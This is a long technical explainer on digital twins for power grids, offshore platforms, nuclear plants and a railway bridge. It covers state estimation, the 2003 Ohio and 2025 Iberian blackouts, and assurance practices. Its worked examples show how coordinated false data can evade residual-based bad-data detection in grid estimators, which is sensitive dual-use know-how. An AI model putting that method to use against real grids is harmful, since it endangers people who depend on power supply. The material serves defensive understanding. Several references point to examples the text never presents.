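Devices at power stations and substations send readings of voltages, power flows and switch positions to a control centre at intervals of a few seconds to several minutes. The readings contain errors, and some equipment has no meter. Many operators therefore use a state estimator, a program that combines the readings with a mathematical model of the network to estimate the voltage at each junction and the flow on each line. A second program, contingency analysis, uses that estimate to simulate the loss of particular lines or generators, as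 the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains. Engineers call a grid N-1 secure if it can lose any one major element without overloading the rest.

Suppose three identical lines share a flow of 180 MW, and each can carry 100 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each, so the grid is secure. Now suppose one line has already failed but the model still includes it. The next failure would put all 180 MW on the last line, but contingency analysis would not show this overload because it assumes all three lines are working.

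Together, the two programs meet most of the definition of a digital twin. Conventional versions contain no machine learning, but researchers are now training neural networks to estimate the grid's state directly from the readings, which can be faster than solving the equations each time. A fuller twin might also forecast demand, track the condition of equipment, or simulate the grid's dynamics in the seconds after a fault. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that machine learning could outperform both conventional software and people at noticing when a system is leaving its safe range, but presents this only as a possibility.

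### Three meters on one line

The usual starting point for state estimation is a linear equation:

z = Hx + e

Here, z is the list of readings and x is the true state of the grid. The matrix H is the network model, which gives the readings that a state would produce if every meter were perfect, and e is the meters' errors. The estimator chooses the state x̂ that fits the readings best. What is left over for each meter is its residual, r = z − Hx̂. To look for bad data, the software adds up the squared residuals, each divided by the meter's typical error σ:

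J = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)² + …

If three meters measure the same flow on one line, each with a typical error of 1 MW, the best estimate is the average of their readings.

| Readings (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residuals (MW) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 99 | 100 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |
| 100, 101, 129 | 110 | −10, −9, 19 | 542 |
| 130, 131, 129 | 130 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |

With three meters and one unknown, ordinary errors push J above 6 only about 5% of the time. In the second row, someone has added 30 MW to the third reading. J is far above 6, and the third meter has the largest residual, so the software can discard that meter and get 100.5 MW from the other two. In the third row, someone has added 30 MW to all three readings. The estimate is wrong by 30 MW, three times the error in the second row, but the residuals are the same as for the unaltered readings.

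Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter proved the general result in 2009. If the false data added to the readings have the form Hc, for any change c in the state, the estimate moves by c and the residuals stay as they were:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

In the example, H is a column of three ones and c is 30 MW. The residual test checks only whether the readings agree with one another according to the network model, not whether they are true. The crack sensor that always read 2 mm short passed a routine data check for a similar reason, although nobody had tampered with it.

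The theorem concerns what the test can detect, not how easy such an attack is. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) notes that an attacker would generally have to alter many measurements in a coordinated way, though the layout of some networks reduces the number to a few. The attacker would also need a good enough model of the grid to know which changes are consistent.

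### What a defence has to add

One defence is to protect some meters so well that nobody can alter their readings. If the third meter is protected and someone adds 30 MW to the other two, the readings are 130, 131 and 99. The estimate is 120 MW and J is 662, so the test raises an alarm. But the protected meter has the largest residual. Software that discarded its reading would estimate 130.5 MW and report a good fit, so the estimator also needs a record of which meter is protected.

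The same algebra shows how many protected meters a grid needs. Let H_P be the rows of H for the protected meters. A hidden change c must leave their readings unchanged, so H_P c = 0. If the protected meters alone determine the whole state, the only solution is c = 0, and no false data of this kind can go undetected. That takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns in the state, in the right places, which could be expensive in a large grid.

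Even then, small changes can go undetected among the ordinary errors. With the third meter protected, a change of δ MW to the other two raises J by an average of 2δ²/3. The average J exceeds the threshold of 6 only when δ is above about 2.4 MW. At that threshold, an estimator that runs every five minutes would also raise about 14 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 13.8 cuts false alarms to about two a week, but the average J then exceeds it only when δ is above about 4.2 MW.

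Independent measurements work the same way as protected ones, provided they really are independent. An operator can get a second source by phoning a power station and asking for the reading on its own panel. A second meter that reports through the same computer as the first protects against a broken meter, but not against someone who controls the computer.

A physical check helps detect false data of the form Hc only if it uses something the estimator leaves out, such as the temperature of a line, which rises with the current, or the maximum output of a generator, which a false estimate might exceed. Checking that the power flowing into a junction equals the power flowing out does not help, because H already contains that law and the false data obey it.

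### Simulated attacks and learned estimators

Power grids mostly use alternating current (AC), for which the relation between state and readings is nonlinear, so the formula Hc is only an approximation. The readings that agree with the AC equations form a curved surface, and *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that residual tests may fail to distinguish false readings on that surface from normal ones. The researchers generated false readings with a method that combines data with the general form of the AC equations, and tried them in simulations of several AC networks. The simulations confirm that the weakness doesn't depend on the linear formula, but they don't measure how likely an attacker would be to gain the necessary access to a working grid.

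Machine learning does not remove this limit. Suppose a neural network estimates the flow on the line with three meters. The meters always agreed to within a few megawatts in its training data, so, as with the two engine thermometers, training does little to determine how much it relies on each. It might learn this rule:

estimate = 0.8z₁ + 0.1z₂ + 0.1z₃

| Change to the honest readings | Ordinary estimate | Learned estimate |
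|---|---|---|
| None | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 30 MW added to the first meter | 110 MW | 124 MW |
| 30 MW added to all three | 130 MW | 130 MW |

On untampered data, the learned rule is only slightly less accurate, with a typical error of about 0.8 MW instead of 0.6 MW, but it is more than twice as sensitive to the first meter. An adversarial input exploits this kind of uneven sensitivity. Engineers could still catch the change in the second row by substituting the network's answer into the measurement equation, which gives residuals of 6, −23 and −25 MW. If the network outputs only the state, someone has to add this check.

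A common response is adversarial training, in which developers include altered readings in the training examples. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) instead proposes a physics-informed neural network for estimating the grid's state when some readings are false. Penalising violations of the power-flow equations should make the model less sensitive to readings that violate them, such as those in the second row of the table. The penalty alone cannot expose the readings in the third row, because they satisfy the equations.

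*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) concerns false readings that are generated by a deep-learning model and contain too little noise. The three-meter line shows why too little noise could be a useful sign. Readings of 130, 130.1 and 129.9 MW give a J of 0.02, and genuine readings would agree that closely only about 1% of the time. The standard test would miss this because it flags only values of J that are too high. However, checking for too little noise would not catch the third row either, because adding a constant to genuine readings preserves their noise. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (2026) addresses the detection of small changes, which are the easiest for ordinary errors to hide.

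The success rate of such a detector on simulated attacks depends on how the researchers generated the false data. An operator deciding whether to install one would have just as much need to know its false-alarm rate on their own grid and the size of the error that remains. An error of 4 MW is trivial on a line with plenty of spare capacity but serious on one at its limit.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

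Investigators traced the start of the August 2003 blackout to ordinary faults in software, communication and tree-trimming. None of the software was AI. The blackout affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated that it cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

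The two most important control rooms belonged to FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio, and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw the reliability of FirstEnergy's grid and others. MISO ran its state estimator every five minutes, although it still considered the tool under development.

At about 12:15, the estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. A line in Indiana had gone out of service, but nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would report its status to the model. An analyst switched off the five-minute trigger to work on the problem, corrected the line's status, and had good results from both the estimator and contingency analysis by 13:07. The analyst then forgot to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch.

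MISO staff discovered this at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. Another line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and tripped (disconnected automatically) at 14:02. It belonged to a neighbouring area, and its status did not reach MISO's model automatically either. At 15:09, an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but the MISO operator wrongly replied that it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model work with the line switched on. The estimator and contingency analysis returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

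A wrong line status has this effect because it makes H wrong. For example, two identical parallel lines should share 200 MW equally. If one trips, accurate meters read 0 and 200 MW, but a model that still includes both lines predicts equal flows. Its best fit is 100 MW on each, with residuals of −100 and +100 MW. Operators cannot tell from the residuals alone whether the readings or the model is wrong. In MISO's case, the check correctly signalled that something was wrong, but operators went almost four hours without a dependable warning tool. The Task Force's simulations found that losing Stuart-Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid, so the loss contributed to the blackout only by disabling the model.

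### Failed alarms and three trees

Separately, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and nothing warned the operators that it had stopped. The rest of the system kept collecting valid data, so they could have checked the grid by searching through many screens, but they didn't know they needed to and took the absence of alarms as a sign that all was well.

The main server running the alarm software failed at 14:41, and its programs moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Pens on some of the paper charts kept drawing a flat line at the last valid value. Technicians had restarted the main server by 15:08 and saw that all its processes were running. The alarms had not returned,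 but the technicians did not ask the operators about them.

Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines failed one after another.

| Line | Time of final trip | Load, as a share of its emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Harding-Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% |
| Hanna-Juniper | 15:32 | 88% |
| Star-South Canton | 15:41 | 93% |

Each of these lines touched a tree that had grown too tall, though none was overloaded. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, which heated them and made them sag. The Star-South Canton line had already tripped and reconnected at 14:27. When a neighbouring utility phoned about it, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because the control room's own tools showed no sign of it.

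After the first of the three lines tripped, FirstEnergy's grid was no longer N-1 secure. FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analyses, and it did not run one then or after losing a 597 MW generating unit at 13:31. MISO could not make up for the missing analysis. At 15:36, its staff phoned FirstEnergy to warn of an overload that would occur if the Hanna-Juniper line failed, but the line had already failed at 15:32.

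From 15:39, lower-voltage lines in northern Ohio began to fail under the diverted power. Another major line, Sammis-Star, tripped just before 16:06. Lines and power stations then disconnected across Ohio and Michigan, and by about 16:12 the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands. Operators had lost track of the grid's condition over the afternoon, and the last and widest stage took only minutes, too little time for them to recover that knowledge.

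The state estimator's failure was only one of several causes. In the investigators' simulations, keeping the 597 MW unit in service removed every overload above emergency limits, even with the first line out. Trimming the trees would also have helped. A working estimator would have given MISO's staff an earlier chance to see the risk, but they would still have had to persuade FirstEnergy to act on it.

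MISO later completed its estimator and put it into full operation. Utilities had not been required to report line outages within any set time, and some updated the shared industry database only once a day. By the time of the report, the industry's reliability body was preparing a rule for regular updates. The Task Force's most important recommendation was to make the voluntary reliability rules mandatory and enforce them with substantial penalties. The US Congress provided for this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

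### What operators could not see in Spain

On 28 April 2025, rising voltage made generators in Spain disconnect in a cascade that blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises the final report of a 49-member expert panel. The panel attributes the blackout to many interacting causes and does not list an AI system among them. Several of its findings concern differences between the grid as operators had modelled it and the grid they were running.

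One gap involved reactive power, which supports voltage but does no useful work. Generators can absorb it to lower a high voltage. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, explains in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that its daily calculations always assumed that generators followed the voltage-control rules. The ENTSO-E Expert Panel found in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) that some did not. The panel also found that many generators' protection settings did not match the requirements or the system's needs, so they could disconnect earlier than a model based on the rules would predict. pv magazine reported that operators had no live display of the difference between the reactive power required and the amount supplied.

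In a statement on the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026), which has an interest in how people apportion blame, stressed in its own defence that all the analyses showed the system meeting its security criteria. The grid still collapsed, so either the criteria omitted this kind of failure or the calculations relied on assumptions that were false that day. Both seem to have been true to some extent.

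Rooftop solar panels made the grid harder to monitor. If a town uses 100 MW and its panels supply 30 MW, the meter at the edge of the town reads 70 MW. If high voltage then makes the panels switch off, the meter reads 100 MW. The reading is accurate, but a model without data on the panels cannot distinguish lost generation from higher demand. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the net load on local grids in Spain rose by about 317 MW shortly before the collapse, partly because small solar systems had switched off. Grid operators could neither monitor nor control most of these systems, and investigators had to use data from inverter manufacturers to study them.

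*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, notes that rapid switching can also outpace contingency tools, which typically run every five or ten minutes or when something triggers them. Operators carried out more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In the final stage, more than 2.5 GW of generation disconnected in about 78 seconds. EPRI also observes that the reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, so its criticisms of the grid operator deserve some caution, but anyone can check whether the information about the tools is public.

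The panel recommends faster monitoring, automatic control of voltage equipment and wider sharing of dynamic grid models. It also wants operators to save a common snapshot of the grid model immediately after a major event to help investigators reconstruct what happened.

### When several twins fail together

A second twin could guard against errors in the first. Voas and colleagues suggest this in NIST's guidance, borrowing from safety-critical software, where separate teams each write a version of a program and a voting step chooses among the outputs. This helps less the more often the versions fail for the same reason.

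Suppose each twin gives a dangerously wrong answer 1% of the time. The table assumes that a shared fault makes every twin wrong in the same way, while other faults are independent.

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Both of two twins wrong | At least two of three twins wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.51% |

A second twin reduces the chance of an undetected error by a factor of 100 if the failures are independent, but only by a factor of two if half of the failures have a shared cause. A third twin lets operators outvote one faulty twin, but it does not protect against shared faults.

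Shared data are one such cause. Ten twins that read the same three meters would all estimate 130 MW in the worked example, and their agreement would add no evidence that the figure was right. As with an insulin twin, retraining on those readings could preserve the error after the meters recovered. Shared software is another cause. FirstEnergy's backup computer took over the stalled alarm program and failed too.

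Twins can also share a model. ENTSO-E offers researchers a dynamic model of the European grid and warns that it is not suitable for studying line protection, special protection schemes or congestion. These limits are reasonable for the model's purpose, but if several organisations built their twins from it, they would all have the same gaps. If those twins agreed about a cascade driven by protection equipment, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

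Voas and colleagues warn that when digital twins are connected, a fault or an intruder in one could corrupt others that use its output as input. They suggest checking data passed between twins, so that each accepts only inputs that meet stated conditions. For a grid, one condition might be that no line's flow exceeds what its equipment can carry. This check would stop gross errors but not a plausible false value. They also recommend a zero-trust design, in which each part of the system protects itself against all the others.

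A twin that gathers every reading in one place can also make it easier to falsify readings undetected. To pass the residual test, an attacker usually has to make coordinated changes to many meters, which is difficult if each meter reports separately. Voas and colleagues point out that an intruder who compromises a central twin gains access to all its data and could make the real system look normal to operators while changing it.

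Operators would still need to share data. In 2003, MISO's model failed because it lacked the status of a neighbour's line, and the Iberian panel wants more data sharing. Operators could share measurements widely but build their models separately, and they could keep a few meters on a channel separate from the twins' main data. If those meters disagreed with all the twins, operators would have a reason to doubt them even when the twins agreed with one another.

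## Keeping twins assured as they change on offshore platforms and in nuclear plants

The grid model that covered northern Ohio in 2003 failed because it still included lines that had gone out of service. Offshore platforms and nuclear plants change more slowly, but they run for decades. As the equipment and the model change, someone has to decide which of a twin's original test results are still valid.

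### An offshore standard for digital twins

DNV, a company that certifies ships and energy equipment, published the first edition of its recommended practice for digital twins, DNV-RP-A204, in November 2020. According to Digital Twin Hub's *Quality assurance of Digital Twins*, DNV developed the method with the engineering company TechnipFMC and tried it on ten projects. GlobalSpec's *Assurance of digital twins* (2023) lists the October 2023 edition as the current one. A company that buys a twin can write the practice, which is not a law, into the supplier's contract. According to DNV (2023), the requirements cover the quality of the twin, the risk of relying on it, its operation and maintenance, and the maturity of the organisations that develop and maintain it.

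DNV grades each function of a twin from 0 to 5 according to what it can do. Vatn (2025) describes this scale in the lecture *Digital Twin*. The examples below apply it to a pump, using definitions from *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (2026).

| Level | Name | Example for a pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standalone | Represents the design before anyone has built the pump |
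| 1 | Descriptive | Shows the current temperature of a bearing |
| 2 | Diagnostic | Detects that the bearing is hotter than it should be |
| 3 | Predictive | Forecasts when the bearing will reach its limit |
| 4 | Prescriptive | Compares repair dates and recommends one |
| 5 | Autonomous | Slows the pump without asking anyone |

The National Academies' definition requires a twin to predict, so a system with functions only at levels 0 to 2 would not meet it.

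A twin at a higher level does not always need more evidence. *Life-cycle Considerations for Trusting a Digital Twin for Safety Demonstrations* (Björklund, Lundteigen and Haugen, 2023), co-written by a DNV employee, explains that the 2020 edition makes the effort proportional to the harm a wrong decision could do. A display that shows whether a safety valve is closed is only descriptive, but it may need stronger evidence than a forecast used to order spare parts. DNV also wants the required confidence in writing, and in Offshore Engineer's *Are O&G Digital Twins Useful?* it described its aim as evidence that a twin will perform "within well-defined limits and to a stated level of confidence over time".

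Before operation, developers specify the model's intended use, required accuracy, input data quality and any simplifications, then show that the model meets the specification. At first, the only evidence may be that the model reproduces the manufacturer's data sheet. Experiments on the real equipment can later reduce the uncertainty. The 2020 edition suggested requalification and continuous assurance for the operating phase.

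DNV assessed Cognite Data Fusion, a data platform on which companies build twins. DNV told Oil IT Journal (2023) that its assessors gathered evidence from interviews, documents, demonstrations and audits. They covered 16 topics, including sensor systems, data quality and change management. The resulting statement of compliance, dated 30 March 2023, predates the current edition and covers the platform, not the predictions of twins that use it. DNV takes responsibility for its assessment, but contracts between Cognite and its customers govern the risks of using the product.

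An assessment can also have an end date. DNV's *Assurance Statement issued to VisCo AS, Norway* (2021) covered a twin as it stood in October 2021 and expired at the end of 2023. An expiry date eventually forces a review, but a retrained model or new sensor could make some of the evidence obsolete within a month.

The best-documented application is Yggdrasil, a Norwegian oil and gas development that Aker BP plans to start up in mid-2027. Its main platform would alternate between four weeks with a crew and two without, and two smaller platforms would be unmanned. The twin is meant to support maintenance, condition monitoring and the management of safety barriers, so that fewer people have to travel offshore. DNV's *Aker BP seeks operational success on Yggdrasil through an advanced digital twin*, which mentions no machine learning, reports that the recommended practice gave Aker BP its first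 traceable and verifiable requirements for suppliers. This is useful evidence, though DNV is describing its own product. Yggdrasil has also not started production, so it is too early to tell whether the twin's advice will remain sound as equipment ages.

### A battery on the seabed

Björklund and colleagues examine ageing through a theoretical example, a seabed battery that has to close a safety valve if the platform above loses power. Software monitors and charges the battery, and engineers test that software on a physics-based twin of the battery, where they can simulate faults that would be unsafe or expensive to produce in a real one. The system should last at least 25 years in a place that is hard to reach.

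Sooner or later, the battery's measured voltage will differ from the twin's prediction. A low voltage could mean higher internal resistance, faster loss of capacity or slower movement of ions, and each requires a different correction to the twin. If the engineers choose the wrong one, the twin may match today's voltage but still mispredict how the battery will behave when it has to close the valve.

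Björklund and colleagues therefore propose two copies of the twin. An online copy runs beside the real battery and reveals deviations. Engineers use an offline copy to test new versions of the software, and update it once they have explained a deviation. Björklund and colleagues recommend updating the offline copy periodically or after particular events, because testing does not require continuous updates.

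A software update can add functions that the twin was not built to test. For example, developers might add a function that detects short circuits inside the battery's cells. If the twin does not model such short circuits, passing a test on the twin does not show that the function works, even though neither the battery nor the twin has changed. Björklund and colleagues recommend basing each requalification on the change the twin needs.

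### Why nuclear regulators began with maintenance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has studied whether it could accept digital twins in nuclear plants. NRC's *Digital Twins* describes their possible functions, from providing information to autonomous control. An NRC briefing (2025) lists regulated activities where twins might help: reporting to the agency, licensing operators with simulators, monitoring components, replaying events and analysing safety.

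Chen, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Assessment of the Application of Digital Twin and Prognostic Tools*, examined two maintenance uses for the agency. One concerns the pumps that circulate water through a pressurised-water reactor. Each pump has a thermal barrier, a heat exchanger that separates the hot reactor water from the pump's seals. A twin would use bearing temperature, vibration and flow to detect a leak in this barrier early.

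The other use concerns heat pipes, sealed tubes that would cool some planned microreactors. A fluid such as sodium evaporates at the hot end of the tube and condenses at the cold end, carrying heat away without moving parts. There is much less evidence for this use. Nobody has long operating experience with such reactors, and the simulations that might supply training data have had only limited validation.

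In *Advancing IST with Digital Twins and Condition Monitoring*, Torres Davis (2025), an NRC engineer, describes both cases as hypothetical studies with synthetic data and says the pump study uses machine learning. The report by Chen and colleagues is research and does not bind the NRC.

Maintenance is an easier place to start because rules already require plants to monitor their equipment. Operators must evaluate their monitoring and preventive maintenance at least once per refuelling cycle or every 24 months, whichever is shorter. An engineering code also allows condition monitoring in place of some standard pump tests. Operators could therefore use a twin to meet an existing requirement. An engineer who doubts the twin's advice usually has time to take an oil sample or measure the vibration separately.

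Chen and colleagues suggest judging a twin by whether it reduces failures that proper maintenance would have prevented. This is the right outcome to measure, but such failures are rare. A plant that averages two per review period would have none in about 14% of periods by chance.

The risk also depends on what the advice replaces. If the twin only prompts extra inspections, a false warning wastes some work. If the plant uses the twin to skip scheduled tests, the twin has more influence and so needs stronger evidence, by the reasoning of ASME's V&V 40 standard. Chen and colleagues expect the NRC's guidance on verifying and validating safety software to apply to twins that affect the maintenance of safety-related equipment.

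### Control, protection and a reactor demonstration

A mistake in controlling a reactor leaves much less time to check the decision. In a chain reaction, most neutrons appear almost immediately, but a small share appears later, which slows changes in power enough for people and machines to control them. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives this share as about 0.75% for PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University. If a control action increased the number of neutrons from one generation to the next by more than that, the reaction could grow without the delayed neutrons, and each generation would last less than a thousandth of a second.

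Reactors therefore have protection systems that shut them down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, whatever the normal controls are doing. Such a system limits the harm a twin's wrong command can do, but it needs its own sensors and software to do this reliably. If a twin gives a dangerous command once a year and the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000, both will fail together about once in 10,000 years, provided their failures are independent. But if 1% of the dangerous commands come from a false reading that also disables the protection system, both will fail together about once a century.

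Purdue's twin has little control over the reactor. Data leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, and the twin cannot move the control rods. It can send commands only to a separate test rod in the reactor pool, which changes the neutron population slightly. The twin's effect on the reactor is therefore limited by what the test rod can physically do.

The twin combines physics models with machine learning. A detailed simulation of the neutrons took about two hours per case, so the researchers trained a neural network on about 2,500 simulated cases to reproduce the neutron field in under a second. To check the simulation against the reactor, they placed more than 60 gold foils at the edge of the core and calculated the neutron flux from the radioactivity the foils acquired.

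| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Simulation and gold foils | 6.75% |
| Neural network and simulation | 3.62% |
| Neural network and gold foils | 17.81% |
| Whole twin and measured reactor power | 9.2% |

The network's error averaged 3.62% over the whole field, but some local errors reached 70%, mostly near the control rods, the neutron source and the boundaries of the modelled region. Its predictions matched the foil measurements less well than the average suggests. The foils were at the edge of the core, so the average may have hidden errors in the places the researchers could measure.

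The last row of the table comes from a test over a full operating cycle, in which operators raised the reactor to 10% and then 65% of full power, shut it down, and repeated the sequence. The 9.2% difference just meets the researchers' target of more than 90% accuracy. They attribute the difference mainly to possible errors in calibrating the control rods' effect and to errors passed from one model to the next. The predictions arrived within the reactor's one-second cycle, although encryption would sometimes delay the three-dimensional display.

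In this test, the twin supported decisions by an operator, who started each forecast before moving a rod. The result therefore covers monitoring and short-term forecasting, not control. Theos and colleagues consider such complete demonstrations uncommon even in research reactors. How to license a control system based on a twin is also unsettled. An $18.5 million Texas programme is studying how to approach the NRC about licensing one, according to the University of Texas at Austin.

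### Counting the readings that miss

Theos and colleagues recommend periodically reassessing models against new readings, which requires a rule for deciding when a mismatch is large enough to matter.

The PUR-1 twin includes an alarm that compares each reading with a prediction. At the paper's example setting, with no extra margin, ordinary noise would set off the alarm on 5% of readings, or three times a minute at one reading a second. The researchers suggest also tracking the alarm rate over time.

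A simple version of this rule uses 95% prediction intervals, ranges that should contain 95% of readings. If the intervals are sound and the readings independent, about 5 of every 100 fall outside. The chance of 12 or more is:

P(12 or more) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 12 to 100 ≈ 0.4%

Engineers could reasonably investigate whenever the count reaches 12. Suppose a pump twin predicts bearing temperature with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and readings then start to differ from its predictions by a constant amount.

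| Shift in the readings | Expected share outside | Chance that the count reaches 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.4% |
| 1.3 °C | 10% | 30% |
| 2.2 °C | 20% | 98% |

The rule reliably catches the larger shift but usually misses the smaller one in a single batch. A count of zero probably means the intervals are too wide, because sound intervals would produce it only 0.6% of the time. A twin can pass any test of this kind if its intervals are wide enough.

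Readings taken close together are rarely independent. If a warm afternoon makes one prediction 3 °C too low, the next will probably be too low as well. In an extreme case, the errors come in runs of ten identical values, so 100 readings contain only ten independent ones. The number of readings outside the expected range still averages five, but it reaches the alarm threshold of 12 whenever two or more of the ten runs fall outside. This happens 8.6% of the time, which is 20 times the false-alarm rate the engineers intended. To correct for this, they can take readings further apart or set the threshold from long records of normal operation that contain the same correlations.

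Monitoring many signals causes a similar problem. PUR-1's controller handles more than 2,000 parameters. If a twin predicted 2,000 of them and engineers applied the rule to each, about nine would reach the threshold in every batch even when nothing was wrong.

Even a true alarm does not identify the cause:

reading − prediction = (true temperature − prediction) + sensor error

An overheating bearing increases the first term and a drifting thermometer increases the second, but the twin receives only their sum. Retraining would be a mistake in both cases because the twin would learn to treat the failing pump or faulty thermometer as normal. Engineers need separate evidence, such as a reading from a second thermometer or an oil sample. Chen and colleagues add that methods for detecting sensor drift can indicate when it begins but cannot correct the readings, and that they work poorly when the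 drift is noisy or prolonged.

### Approving each change or a plan of changes

Once engineers know what has changed, they may need to update the twin. A regulator could require new approval for every update, so that its experts review each version before anyone relies on it. This makes sense for a change that gives the twin a new task. However, operators might keep using a model they know is outdated because replacing it would take months of paperwork.

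The FDA allows another approach for medical AI, in which a manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what they might affect. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The following table gives a hypothetical plan of this kind for a twin that detects leaks in reactor pumps. It is not an NRC or FDA rule.

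| Change | Treatment | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a thermometer with the same model | Within the plan | The new one agrees with an independent reading |
| Retrain the same network on recent data | Within the plan | It passes fixed tests, including simulated leaks |
| Add a new type of sensor | Fresh approval | Earlier tests did not cover its faults |
| Detect a different kind of fault | Fresh approval | The twin has a new intended use |
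| Use the twin to skip scheduled tests | Fresh approval | A wrong answer could do more harm |

The plan has to limit the total change as well as the change in each update. If every retrained version may have an error up to 2% larger than the one before, ten updates could increase the error by 22% without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the one the regulator originally approved would prevent this. The plan also has to keep the twin within a stated operational domain, like the one the Bluebird team proposes to define for its airspace twin.

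Retraining can change a twin's explanations, as it can with networks that predict engine wear. Chen and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules that can approximate a more complex model. If developers rebuild the tree with new data, different rules may lead to the same output. A plan could require developers to compare the explanations for a fixed set of cases before and after retraining, and have an engineer review any that change.

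Chen and colleagues also discuss running a new version beside the old one without letting it affect operations, which amounts to a shadow trial. This works well for common events but is slow for rare faults. If a company has 40 pumps that each leak about once in ten years, the trial would cover about four leaks a year. Even if the new version detected 30 in a row, which would take more than seven years, it could still be missing up to about 10% of leaks. The old version's warnings would also prompt early repairs, so few leaks would develop fully during the trial. By the end, the plant might have changed enough that the twin would need another update.

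Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported that in early 2025 the NRC was still considering whether AI in nuclear plants needed its own regulatory guide. Torres Davis recommended pilot projects and guidance on using twins in equipment testing. Energy Central reports that the agency finalised Part 53, a more flexible set of licensing rules, in early 2026, and argues that these rules will make twins easier to include in a licence. A pilot on pumps could test a plan for updating the twin at modest risk if the plant kept its scheduled tests, which would show whether the updated twin had missed anything.

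## Responsibility and audit records for bridges and coastal roads

An update plan for a digital twin sets out which versions its operators may use. After an accident, investigators also need to know which version was running, what it recommended and who acted on it. In November 2026, the University of Bath published a policy brief on this problem, *Who is accountable when a digital twin gets it wrong?* The university's announcement, *New Institute for Policy Research policy brief calls for stronger safeguards* (2026), gives two British examples. One is a twin of a railway bridge near Stafford, and the other models how erosion, landslips and flooding could cut off roads on the Isle of Wight.

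### The railway bridge near Stafford

Network Rail, which owns the bridge, had it built as part of an upgrade to the West Coast Main Line. Engineers installed fibre-optic sensors during construction. Each sensor reflects one wavelength of light, which shifts when the steel around it stretches. In *Digital twinning of self-sensing structures using the statistical finite element method*, Febrianto, Butler and colleagues (2021) used sensors at 108 places, each accurate to about 5 microstrain, or 0.005 mm of stretch per metre of steel.

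According to the Centre for Digital Built Britain (CDBB), the readings travel over 4G to a database and a web dashboard. An algorithm uses the bridge as a scale to estimate the weight on each axle as a train crosses at speed. The twin is meant to help the managers of the bridge and the route decide when the bridge needs maintenance, with fewer inspections by people on ropes. Digital Twin Hub's *Digital Twin Journeys* adds that sensors make monitoring less subjective than inspection by people.

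The AI in this twin is mostly in research versions. Febrianto and colleagues split each reading into three parts:

measured strain = strain from a physics model + model error + sensor noise

The physics model calculates how the beams bend under a train. The software learns from the sensor readings how large the model's error tends to be, and can then estimate the strain in places with no sensor. Febrianto and colleagues class this as physics-informed machine learning. In *Towards Multilevel Modelling of Train Passing Events on the Staffordshire Bridge*, Bull, Jeon and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to 20 of the more than 34,000 crossings on record. CDBB's account of the dashboard mentions neither model.

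When Bull and colleagues compared the strain curves, one of those 20 crossings looked abnormal, apparently because of a wrong speed measurement. The simple rules that sort trains by their axles had not flagged it. An unusual strain curve can therefore come from a fault in an instrument that does not measure strain.

CDBB reports that the heaviest load among the first 18,000 trains, a 750-metre freight train, used less than 15% of the bridge's capacity. It concludes that loads and speeds could safely increase, and that future bridges could have half the structural support. The readings only partly support these conclusions, because they do not test the model near the bridge's limit. Fatigue also increases faster than load. Under the Paris law with an exponent of 3, doubling the stress range makes a crack grow eight times as fast. Raising the permitted load would also be a new intended use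 for the model, and errors would have more serious consequences than they do when it is used to schedule the next inspection.

### Coastal roads on the Isle of Wight

The Isle of Wight model is a demonstrator from the UK government's National Digital Twin Programme, which describes it in *Asset resilience, emergency planning and response* (2023). Work began in July 2022. One tool assesses which infrastructure is vulnerable, and another shows the effects of different events. The council, the police, the fire and ambulance services and the local NHS trust would use the tools to decide which roads and services to protect and how to respond when something fails. The case study singles out the Military Road, where coastal erosion often causes landslips.

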